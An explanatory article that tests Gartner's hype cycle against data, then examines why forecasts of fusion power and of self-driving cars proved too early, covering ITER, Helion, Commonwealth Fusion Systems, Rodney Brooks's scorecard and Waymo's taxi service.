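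The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies move from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover.

If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half of all technologies must fall into the trough, because a fifth of the total recover and only four in ten of those in the trough do. Out of 100 technologies, roughly 20 complete the cycle, 30 get stuck in the trough and 50 never enter it. That last group would include successes that had no slump as well as technologies that faded without much excitement. On these numbers, all three predictions about the shape of the curve do badly, although some technologies do follow the cycle.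 The Economist's examples are British railways in the nineteenth century and the internet, where money raised in a bubble paid for track and cables that were useful after the crash.

The estimates are rough. Some technologies that The Economist counted as stuck may need more time, which would make six in ten too high. The article quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who calls this "vibe-based data" and says it is hard to draw definite conclusions from it.

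### How long the cycle takes

The fourth prediction, about timing, is easier to test. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined charts for the utility industry from 2003 to 2009, and Dedehayir and Steinert later reported that technologies had moved along the curve at an average of 0.23 stages a year. To pass through all five stages in Gartner's normal time of five to eight years, a technology has to cover between 0.625 and 1 stage a year. At the average speed, the whole cycle takes almost 22 years, longer than even the long-fuse technologies are supposed to need.

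The 22-year figure is extrapolated from seven years of charts, so it assumes that the technologies would have kept moving at the same pace. Utilities also buy equipment that lasts for decades, and they may be slower than most industries to adopt new technology. A phone app could move much faster. Still, the observed speed is about a third of the slowest that Gartner considered normal, which is a large gap to attribute to the choice of industry.

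Gartner's own estimates vary just as widely. The page for its *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) gives the usual time as three to five years. But Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst who wrote a book on the hype cycle with Fenn, told The Irish Times, in *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, that cycles can last from 10 to 30 years. His example was customer relationship management, the methods and software companies use to keep track of their customers, which took about 20 years.

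Speech recognition took longer still. Mullany cites it as one of the technologies on the 1995 chart that seemed almost finished but needed decades more. Eight years after that chart, desktop speech recognition had moved backwards into the trough, although technologies are supposed to move only forwards along the curve.

### Tests with news, search and investment data

Studies of Gartner's charts have to accept Gartner's judgement of when a technology was at its peak, which can be disputed even for famous cases. The Economist says cloud computing grew steadily "with no euphoria and no bust". Yet in Comms Business' *Gartner’s 2009 Hype Cycle evaluates maturity of 1,650 technologies* (2009), Fenn places it at the peak of inflated expectations. Both could be right if cloud computing was overhyped while its sales rose steadily.

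Other researchers have therefore looked for the curve in data that Gartner did not produce. Rantanen (2016), in *Hype cycle detection for certain waste management technologies*, counted news articles about 16 technologies and related concepts, such as waste incineration and landfill gas, in the United States, Germany and Brazil. The counts ran from the first available article to March 2015. The counts for two of the 16 closely resembled the hype cycle in the United States, as did those for two others in Germany. Three more might have been approaching a peak. The database had too few Brazilian articles to show any trend.

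No technology clearly followed the curve in both countries, which is a problem for a model meant to describe how people in general react to new things. But article counts measure only attention. Rantanen's method counts enthusiastic and scathing articles alike, so it could miss a collapse in expectations that the press covered heavily. Waste treatment also gets less publicity than consumer electronics, and may have less hype to lose.

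In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied three technologies with little in common: internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. They concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot, and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact.

Generative AI is the most recent test, and so far its path across Gartner's charts appears to follow the hype cycle closely. The term was in one of the firm's hype cycle reports as early as 2020, according to *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024). By 2024 it had passed the peak, and *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports that it was further down on the 2025 chart for AI. Gartner attributed this to companies struggling to show a return. They had spent an average of $1.9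 million on generative AI projects in 2024, but fewer than 30% of the people in charge of AI said that their chief executives were happy with the results.

Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026), in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, checked this placement against public data. According to Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?*, they looked at venture capital investment, new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage. News coverage fluctuated, but overall they found strong growth and no trough. Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which they suspect was because students were on holiday.

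This is good evidence that the public and investors had not lost interest, but it doesn't settle whether Gartner was wrong. Gartner's argument was about companies' disappointment with their returns, and none of the five indicators measures that. Investment also rises on the way up to a peak, so a slump could still follow. The researchers call their work exploratory. Since Gartner's chart gives no date for the bottom of the trough, data from a single year couldn't refute the placement.

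### Why recovery looks normal

Many people find the curve convincing, even if most technologies don't follow it. Mullany, whom Gerard quotes at length, blames two biases. In hindsight, people remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. They also remember the technologies that succeeded, which are all around them, and forget the ones that failed.

The Economist's figures illustrate the second bias, survivorship. Of every 100 technologies, 50 fall into the trough, and 20 of those recover while 30 do not. Someone who looks back years later at the technologies in daily use will find, of those 50, only the 20 that recovered. The other 30 are harder to recall. The Economist mentions carbon nanotubes, Web3 (a proposed internet built on blockchains) and the idea that everyone would own a 3D printer.

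Gartner's charts are selective in the same way. Failed technologies drop off around the trough, new ones join on the left, and those on the right are the survivors. Every year's chart therefore shows technologies all along the curve, even though most of those on the left will never reach the right-hand end.

This matters most to people invested in a technology that has just crashed. Gerard complains that promoters of Bitcoin and blockchains regularly use the hype cycle to argue that a slump is only a stage on the way to success. The Economist estimates that a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of getting out. Investors who know nothing else about the technology should start from that base rate, then ask whether anyone already uses it for something they couldn't do as well without it. Fosdick's original article recommended much the same check.

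### How much Gartner's defence answers

Gartner presents the hype cycle mainly as advice on when to adopt a technology. Companies should not buy something because it is fashionable, or ignore it because it has gone out of fashion. This advice is reasonable even if only a minority of technologies recover. Linden and Fenn called the model a "useful educational tool" and recommended other methods, such as scorecards, for ranking technologies against each other.

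Gartner also accepts that some technologies "fall off along the way", and a speaker in its *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says only that a technology "might actually" reach the plateau. Linden and Fenn had already described extinct technologies in 2003, so Gerard is a little unfair to treat the label "obsolete before plateau", in a 2018 report, as a late admission. It is therefore wrong to accuse Gartner of promising that everything on the chart will succeed. But six in ten is more than "some" suggests, and the curve still has no branch for the technologies that fail.

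Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center said that the hype cycle is not specifically based on data, but that Gartner's view of how far a technology has spread often matches that of other elite observers. This agreement supports the charts as a summary of informed opinion at the time, but supports them less well as forecasts, because elite observers can all be wrong together.

The defence does not address timing. Gartner still tells clients that the chart helps with "predicting their trajectory and impact", and a label such as "five to ten years" is a forecast with a deadline, even if the curve is educational. These labels could be scored by counting how many of the technologies labelled "five to ten years" in, say, 2010 had reached 30% of their target audience by 2020. A fair test would have to follow every technology on the old chart, including those that Gartner later dropped.

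## Why has fusion power taken longer than forecast?

Few technologies have missed as many forecast dates as fusion power. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within twenty years. As of December 2026, nobody has sold electricity from fusion. The physics was harder than early researchers expected, governments spent less than the fastest plans required, and the largest fusion machine has had years of manufacturing trouble. Some of the confusion arises because "achieving fusion" can mean either a laboratory result or a power station with customers.

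### What a fusion plant has to do

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius and stay hot and dense long enough for many nuclei to fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms. Some machines hold the plasma with magnets, most often in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Others crush a small pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen.

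Physicists measure progress by the gain, or Q, which is the ratio of the energy fusion releases to the energy the machine delivers to the fuel. Producing net electricity is harder than reaching a gain above 1, because the plant has to produce more electricity than it consumes, including what the lasers or magnets, pumps and cooling use. A commercial plant also has to do this reliably, at a price customers will pay.

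The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, passed the first of these tests in December 2022. Its 192 lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. The lasers drew 422 megajoules of electricity according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), or about 300 according to the laboratory's announcement. On either figure, the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity or less, and it came out as heat and radiation, not electricity.

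Much of that gap comes from the lasers, which turn less than 1% of their electricity into light. The government built them mainly for nuclear weapons research, where efficiency hardly matters. With lasers that were 10% efficient, the same pulse would need about 20 megajoules of electricity. A plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would have to get about 51 megajoules from each pellet to break even, or 16 times the 2022 yield. The laboratory had reached 8.6 megajoules by April 2025. But a power plant would also have to fire its lasers several times a second, and the facility fires roughly once a day.

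Both optimists and pessimists misjudged the National Ignition Facility, which first achieved ignition in 2022. The laboratory's own campaign had aimed to do so by 2012, while a 2016 Energy Department review had questioned whether the facility could ever ignite a pellet in its existing form.

Developers would still face hard engineering problems after producing net electricity. Deuterium-tritium fusion releases fast neutrons that damage the machine and make parts of it radioactive. Mohamed Abdou, a UCLA engineer cited by TechSpot, has said that a failure in the plasma chamber could force a full shutdown and months of repairs. Tritium is very rare in nature and half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so a plant has to breed its own, which researchers have done only in the laboratory. A plant also has to produce power steadily. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international ITER project,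 expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time.

### Was it always thirty years away?

According to an old joke, fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested this in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* by collecting remarks from 45 publications dated 1986 to 2022. For each remark, they recorded the predicted number of years until fusion, distinguishing a first demonstration plant, which sends power to the grid, from a first commercial plant. They concluded that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking".

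Straight lines fitted to the study's estimates show the predicted wait falling by 0.25 years per year for a demonstration plant and 0.43 for a commercial one. (One sentence in the article swaps these two slopes, but the table and the following sentence have them right.) The wait would have fallen by a full year every year if forecasters had kept to one date, and not at all if fusion were always the same number of years away, as the joke has it. Taken at face value, the slope for a demonstration plant means that its expected date moved about seven and a half years later every decade. Neither slope is statistically significant (p-values of 0.21 and 0.17), so the straight lines can't rule out the joke.

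A curve fits better, and it puts a demonstration plant 19.3 years away in 1992 (an expected date of 2011), 28.3 in 2002 (2030), 27.8 in 2012 (2040) and 17.8 in 2022 (2040). These figures are points on the curve, not averages of what people said in those years. Researchers' expected date therefore moved back by almost thirty years between 1992 and 2012, then held steady for the next ten. Takeda and colleagues interpret the recent fall in the expected wait as a sign of accelerating progress and give private companies some of the credit. It could also mean that the companies' optimism influenced everyone else's expectations, and nobody will know which explanation is right until nearer 2040.

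Little data supports the early part of the curve. The only estimate for a demonstration plant from before 2000 is a 1989 remark that fusion was 10 or 20 years away. Some later entries are forecasts of a different milestone. A 2020 article said that a burning plasma, in which fusion supplies most of the heat, would come in 2035 at the earliest. The data count this physics experiment as a power plant 15 years away.

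The bigger problem with the data is that 11 of the 26 estimates for a commercial plant are versions of the joke that fusion is always decades away, such as the complaint that it "has been 50 years away since I was a boy".

Takeda and colleagues assumed that anyone who repeats a number more or less believes it. But one of the 50-year entries comes from a book whose stated purpose was to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. The number in that joke was 50 in every version from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 on, so part of the measured progress comes from the change in the joke. Without the entries that repeat the joke, the estimates for a commercial plant fall a little faster, by about six years a decade, but only 15 remain and the trend could still easily be due to chance.

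Some of the dates have now passed, which allows a more direct check. Leaving out the jokes, seven of the remarks can be compared with events:

| Published | Remark | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Fusion 10 or 20 years away | Missed |
| 1989 | Large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest, probably 2030 or later | Right so far |
| 1991 | A payoff 30 years away | Missed |
| 2000 | At least 25 years away | Right |
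| 2005 | Demonstration plant running in 2025 | Missed |
| 2006 | Commercial fusion at least 20 years away | Right |
| 2016 | Commercial electricity probably 10 years away | Missed |

All four remarks that said when fusion power would arrive were too early, and all three that gave only a minimum time have held. The sceptics deserve some credit, but "no earlier than" forecasts are easier to get right.

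### How much was it a matter of money?

Fusion researchers usually argue that governments never provided the funding on which the forecast dates depended. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with five levels of funding. At the highest level, a demonstration reactor would run in 1990. At the next three, it would run in 1993, 1998 and 2005. At the lowest, the agency expected that practical fusion power might never come. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but it did not provide the money to match. Oil prices fell, and by the 1990s the fusion budget, adjusted for inflation, was well below the lowest level in the plan.

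The 1976 plan's dates depended on funding that it did not receive, so it is wrong to cite 1990 as a missed forecast. This defence does not apply to people who gave dates without conditions, because predicting when a technology will arrive also means predicting whether someone will pay for it.

No one knows whether the money would have been enough, either. The United States did pay for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which started up in 1982 and was supposed to produce about as much fusion power as was used to heat the plasma. At its best, in 1994, it produced 10.7 megawatts from roughly 40 megawatts of heating, a gain of less than 0.3. One reason is that a plasma holds its heat less well as the heating increases, which experimenters established only after the 1976 plan was published. With a bigger budget, they would have discovered this sooner, but the designers of the reactor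 planned for 1990 would still have had to deal with it.

ITER is a better test of the funding argument, because its partners committed billions to a single machine. It is an experimental tokamak in southern France, designed to release ten times as much energy as its heating systems deliver to the plasma, without generating electricity. Its managers have repeatedly moved the date of first plasma, when the machine first switches on:

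| Year of plan | Expected start | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

In 2024 the planned start was as many years away as it had been in 2006. The last row slightly overstates the delay, because the 2025 date was for a brief test at low energy and the 2034 date is for research with a more complete machine. But the experiments with deuterium and tritium, which matter most, were also delayed, from 2035 to 2039.

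Several of the causes were technical. Sections of the steel vacuum vessel arrived with edges too far out of shape to weld together as planned. Cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which protect the very cold magnets from heat, had corroded and cracked. Workers had to remove a section they had already installed, and the French nuclear regulator held up the assembly of the vessel. The pandemic also closed factories. These parts weren't late because someone had refused to pay for them, though more money might have bought more prototypes and inspections. Politics also contributed. The partners all wanted their own industries to make components, so pieces from several continents had to fit together to within millimetres.

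### Helion's changing goals

Lack of money also explains less of the delay than it once did. According to TechSpot, investors put $3.8 billion into fusion start-ups in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Helion, a Washington state company backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, has given the earliest date for fusion power.

Helion's machine forms two plasmas shaped like smoke rings, fires them at each other and squeezes the merged plasma with magnets. As the plasma expands again, it pushes on the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the machine needs no steam turbine. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* argues that a machine which recovers 95% of its input energy can produce net electricity even if fusion releases less energy than was put into the fuel. The arithmetic is sound, but the design depends on very efficient recovery.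 If each pulse uses 50 megajoules and 95% comes back, fusion has to supply only 2.5 megajoules of electricity, plus whatever the rest of the plant needs. If only 80% comes back, the 2.5 megajoules rises to 10.

Helion's dates have slipped before. In 2014 it aimed for a net energy gain within three years, according to the investment researchers at Contrary Research. Helion (2021) announced that Polaris, its seventh prototype, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Polaris has reached a plasma temperature of 150 million degrees and produced measurable deuterium-tritium fusion, according to Nuclear News' *Fusion roundup* (2026). But Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* found no published results that confirm net power.

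Helion has since changed its goal for Polaris. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* now describes Polaris as a machine to "demonstrate electricity from fusion", which means that some fusion energy reaches the capacitors that store its electricity. A machine could do that while losing energy on every pulse. Helion's *Frequently asked questions* explains that "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion. People do draw the boundary in different places when they calculate a gain, but Helion could have said where it drew its own instead of choosing a much easier target.

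Helion has also softened its wording about Orion, the plant it is building to supply Microsoft. In July 2025 the company said it was on track to provide energy from the plant by 2028 (Helion, 2025). In an older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it expected electricity by 2028 and at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up. It now promises only "initial operations beginning in 2028" in *The world's first fusion power plant*. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company does not define the phrase, and that an executive ruled out full power before 2029 or 2030.

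The later date for full power is a small change, since the 2023 agreement with Microsoft already allowed until 2029 to reach 50 megawatts. It is now unclear whether Orion will send any electricity to the grid in 2028. Permits are not the obstacle for now. The American Nuclear Society's *Helion secures new licenses from Washington* (2026) reports that the state has granted licences for radioactive materials and air emissions.

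Several physicists doubt that Helion's machine can work as described. John Slough, a co-founder who has since split with the company, told Scientific American that plasmas fired together so fast become unstable and lose their magnetic field before enough fusion can happen. David Kirtley, the chief executive, replies that Slough relies on dated one-dimensional models and that many instabilities don't have time to grow during such a short pulse.

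Kirtley and a colleague (2023) assume that the nuclei stay much hotter than the electrons, which reduces the energy the machine must put in. Karl Lackner's group at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics objects to this assumption and calculates that collisions between nuclei and electrons would even out the temperatures and make the requirements much more demanding. Helion replies that the temperature difference only has to last until the pulse ends.

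Researchers also disagree about how long the plasma must last. *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026) calculates that a reactor of this type, burning deuterium and helium-3, must confine its plasma for more than 10 milliseconds if its peak magnetic field is below 25 tesla. Helion puts the requirement at hundreds of microseconds to milliseconds. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admitted he is on the pessimistic side about every fusion company. Helion responds that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

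These replies are coherent, but they depend on numbers that outsiders can't check. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says that direct recovery would be a real advantage if it works, but that Helion's reluctance to publish makes its progress hard to assess.

### Pilot plants and commercial plants

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of MIT, is taking a more conventional approach. It is building SPARC, a compact tokamak with magnets made from high-temperature superconductors. SPARC should produce 50–100 megawatts of fusion power and a gain above 10, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), but it will not generate electricity.

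In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) expected SPARC to be running in 2025. In August 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) put the start of operations "in coming months". Shankland works for the company, and the confidence in the title is partly salesmanship, but some evidence supports it. The company says that outside experts' main worry was whether anyone could build the magnets, and it has now tested 13 of the large ones with consistent results. After first plasma, operators will raise the power in steps until the gain passes 1.

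The company plans to follow SPARC with ARC, a power plant in Virginia. World Nuclear News reports that ARC, at about 400 megawatts of electricity, should supply the grid in the early 2030s. That date has barely moved since 2018, when MIT and the newly founded company spoke of a working pilot plant within 15 years. Because SPARC is late, the company now has less time to learn from it before building ARC.

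Pacific Fusion, which plans to crush its fuel with pulses of electric current, is at an earlier stage. It recently broke ground on a test facility in Albuquerque, New Mexico, but this does not yet show whether it can build a power plant.

Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, wants people to distinguish pilot plants from commercial ones. TechSpot reports that he is confident a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s, but he expects early plants to need about ten years of testing and a commercial reactor to arrive around the middle of the century. Fusion companies are more optimistic about pilot plants, and ARC may produce net electricity sooner than Cowley expects. If ARC started up in 2033 and then needed the same ten years of testing, fusion power would mature in about 2043.

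## How did forecasts of self-driving cars compare with what happened?

Most of the prominent forecasts of self-driving cars from the 2010s were wrong. Their dates were usually several years too early, and many were for a car that a family could buy and send anywhere, which is still not on sale. Driverless taxis, however, are in commercial use, and by October 2026 people were paying for more than 500,000 rides a week in Waymo's cars.

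Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Fortune describes the system Tesla sells to car owners this way. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver takes over when the car signals. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over, but only within limits such as a mapped area or good weather. Level 5 has no such limits, and no company claims to have reached it.

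### What the companies promised

Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, cites a historian's finding that General Motors promised at the 1939 World's Fair that autonomous vehicles would arrive by 1960, and repeated the promise at the 1964 fair.

The modern round of forecasts began with Google in September 2012, when its co-founder Sergey Brin spoke at the signing of a Californian law on testing driverless cars. Reports of his forecast differed. According to Garnier (2012), in *Google’s self-driving cars get green light*, Brin said that people could count "on one hand" the years until they would experience the technology. MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported that he expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade. Four years later, MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* described a promise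 that they would be available to everyone in five years. The last of these forecasts was plainly wrong. The ten-year forecast is defensible, because Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was running taxis with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, Arizona, by 2019.

Chris Urmson, who ran the project, also made a weaker and a stronger forecast. The weaker one, reported in the World Economic Forum's *The move to a driverless future* (2015), was that commercialisation would begin between 2017 and 2020, which is roughly when it did. But when asked when people could buy a self-driving car, he said in about four years (Fortune, 2015). He had a 12-year-old son and wanted him never to need a driving licence.

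According to the same Fortune article, most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was at least a decade away. Over the next two years, many of them predicted earlier dates. Most of the forecasts below come from Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that collected them with their original sources.

| Made | Forecaster | Promise | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
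| Aug 2013 | Nissan | Cars for consumers that drive themselves in city traffic, by 2020 | Not on sale |
| Oct 2014 | Audi | A new A8 that can drive itself with full autonomy, in 2017 | Not on sale |
| Oct 2014 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A car whose owner can sleep until it arrives, in five or six years, plus two or three for regulators | Not on sale |
| Jan 2016 | Andrew Ng, Baidu | A large number of self-driving cars on the road by 2019 | A few small fleets |
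| Aug 2016 | nuTonomy | Self-driving taxis in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities by 2020 | No commercial service |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | A high-volume level 4 car with no steering wheel, working as a taxi in 2021 | No such car |
| Oct 2017 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Fully autonomous cars on the road within four years | Waymo's taxis near Phoenix |
| Apr 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None |

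Musk's 2019 forecast was unusually specific. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes him as saying that the software would have all its features by the end of 2019, that people would no longer need to look out of the window by the second quarter of 2020, and that some regulators would start to approve it by the end of 2020. The million robotaxis would mostly be customers' own cars. According to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*, owners could earn $30,000 a year by sending their cars out to pick up passengers, and Tesla would take 25 to 30 percent of the revenue. Tesla first carried passengers with no employee in the car in January 2026.

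Some people expected a longer wait. In February 2013 Robert Hartwig, who headed an insurance industry institute, estimated that truly autonomous vehicles would populate American roads in 15 to 20 years (2028 to 2033). It is too early to judge that forecast, but it already looks much more realistic than the carmakers' dates. In 2014 Daimler's chairman said that cars able to drive without human intervention could be on the market by 2025. That was cautious compared with the forecasts made in 2016, but people still could not buy such a car by then.

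### Did none of them come true?

Brooks has kept a tally of industry forecasts since 2017, when he copied a set from the Driverless Future site. In January 2026 his list had 20 forecasts, of which 18 were due by the end of 2025. He judged that none of the 18 had come true, even late. In 2022 he had reached the same conclusion about the 17 forecasts then due on a slightly different list of 23.

Many of the forecasts can be judged without real dispute. More than half of the 26 on the Driverless Future site concern a named company's own product, such as the Audi A8, so even a reader who thinks Waymo's cars are fully driverless has to mark the Audi forecast wrong.

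The evidence that forecasts failed is weaker for those about the industry as a whole. Huang expected fully autonomous cars "on the road" by late 2021, without saying whose or how many. Raj Nair of Ford expected level 4 cars, which may be limited to a restricted area, to reach the market by 2020. Waymo's taxis in Arizona could satisfy either forecast, if selling rides counts as reaching the market. Brooks rejects such cases because the cars rely on remote staff when they get stuck, which he considers less than level 4. If such cases count, a few of the forecasts on the site came true, but only as a first small service, when most readers would have pictured cars in showrooms.

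Judging a forecast depends heavily on its wording, as Toyota's plan for 2020 shows. The site lists the plan among forecasts of driverless cars, but Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* explains that Toyota meant cars that could get on and off a highway and change lanes without input from the driver. A level 2 system can do that while the driver watches.

### Brooks's own forecasts

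Brooks started his own scorecard on January 1, 2018, because he thought the press and the public expected too much too soon. He has promised to update it until 2050. He gives each prediction a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date or both, or labels it "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He adds dated comments beside each prediction and colours its date to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

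His most disputed forecast is still that no robotaxi service would let passengers choose their stops freely before 2032. He doesn't count Waymo's San Francisco service because it uses remote staff. The obvious objection is that he changed the criterion after the event, since the 2018 entry doesn't mention remote staff. It describes the service as what "Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today", which is a fair description of what a Waymo passenger gets.

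In January 2019, in a comment on a simpler taxi forecast, Brooks wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". He wrote this years before Waymo opened in San Francisco, so he did not invent the condition to rescue the forecast. But the condition excludes people who operate the car remotely, and Brooks himself describes Waymo's staff as giving occasional high-level commands, such as where on the road to go next. He agrees that this differs from a driver taking back the wheel.

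Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the cars were believed to need human help every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator figures showing that Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or once every 206 miles. They may get help more often than that if they also receive advice without stopping. Even so, a car that covers 200 miles between such stops is doing nearly all of its own driving, so the 2032 forecast looks too pessimistic.

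Brooks did much better on the number of cities. He expected a simpler kind of driverless taxi, with fixed stops and restrictions on weather and hours, to reach ten major American cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo had five cities at the end of 2025 and passed ten during 2026. Brooks also required that people drive the cars at other times, which Waymo doesn't do. He seems to have had the order wrong. He thought taxis with fixed stops would spread widely before any company let riders choose their own stops, but Waymo largely skipped fixed stops.

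Several of Brooks's other correct predictions were easy to make. He said that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would not open before 2021, and that garages where cars park themselves would not be profitable before 2023. Neither exists, but in 2022 he noted that hardly anyone was trying to build them and questioned whether he deserved credit.

In 2018 Brooks also predicted that battery-electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Enthusiasts called this pessimistic, and one critic used it to argue that his forecasts about driverless cars could not be trusted either. Brooks replied in 2022 that the share had been only 1.7% in 2020 and would have to double four times in seven years to get near 30%. The share was 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers were hurrying to use a federal tax credit before it expired. Brooks expected less than 8% for the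 full year and now says he was "way too optimistic".

The forecast was literally correct, since 30% was not reached before 2027. Brooks is marking himself against an unstated expectation that it would be reached fairly soon afterwards. That standard is stricter than it needed to be, and the opposite of how he treats the taxi forecast.

### From a family car to a taxi fleet

When Brooks made these forecasts, "self-driving car" usually meant a private car that would take its owner wherever they asked. It now mostly means a driverless taxi service like Uber. The change began before the early deadlines had passed. Ford's 2016 announcement, reproduced in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), described a car designed for ride-hailing, and Ford's chief executive thought sales to the public would take several more years. Ford also decided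 to skip level 3 because handing control back and forth between car and driver was a problem in itself.

A driverless taxi fleet is easier to build than a self-driving car for private buyers. The operator chooses the streets, maps them in detail, and can stop the service in bad weather. It can spread the price of expensive sensors over many rides a day, and its staff can clean, charge and rescue the cars. A private buyer would expect the car to work without that support, even on a holiday in the mountains.

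Even in a mapped area, it took years to get from a demonstration, in which the car only had to complete its trip, to a service that could cope with whatever happens over millions of trips. In 2017, Musk expected drivers to be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, but in the same remarks he said that a car that crashes one time in a thousand is no good to someone who wants to sleep in it. At Waymo's September 2026 volume in California, about 357,000 rides a week, a failure on one ride in a thousand would mean roughly 50 failures a day.

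Many of these failures involve situations that nobody would think to test. In November 2025 Brooks was taking a delivery from a lorry on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out over the tailgate, when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of the car to make it back up. It tried twice more to get past, then turned round and left, probably with remote help. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round at once.

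Serious crashes are even rarer, so it takes a long time to prove that self-driving cars are safe. About 43,000 people died on American roads in 2021, and Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, or about 70 million miles per death. Waymo's whole California fleet now takes about six months to drive that far. The small test fleets of 2016 could not have driven enough miles to show that they were safer than human drivers.

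### Cruise and the San Francisco power cut

One bad incident can also end a service. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, missed a launch date in 2019. Emerj quotes the announcement by its chief executive, Dan Ammann, that Cruise needed many more test miles and would not launch a driverless service that year. Cruise later became the first company to run a regular driverless service in central San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit, and Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and closed it down in December 2024. By then Cruise had admitted that staff intervened a few percent of the time.

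Waymo's most visible failure came on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that this was safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

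The company said afterwards that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks sees the episode as a sign that Waymo had deployed at scale with a safeguard meant for early testing. It also shows that a small remote team can serve a large fleet only while cars get stuck at different times, since a power cut or an earthquake affects all of them at once. Waymo also relies on physical help, paying gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

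### The position in December 2026

Waymo has grown faster than Brooks expected in January, when he thought it had a good chance of doubling from five cities to ten during the year. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September, and Sundar Pichai, the head of Waymo's parent company Alphabet, said 15 in October. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, compared with the estimates of 800 and 500 that Brooks used a year earlier. In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

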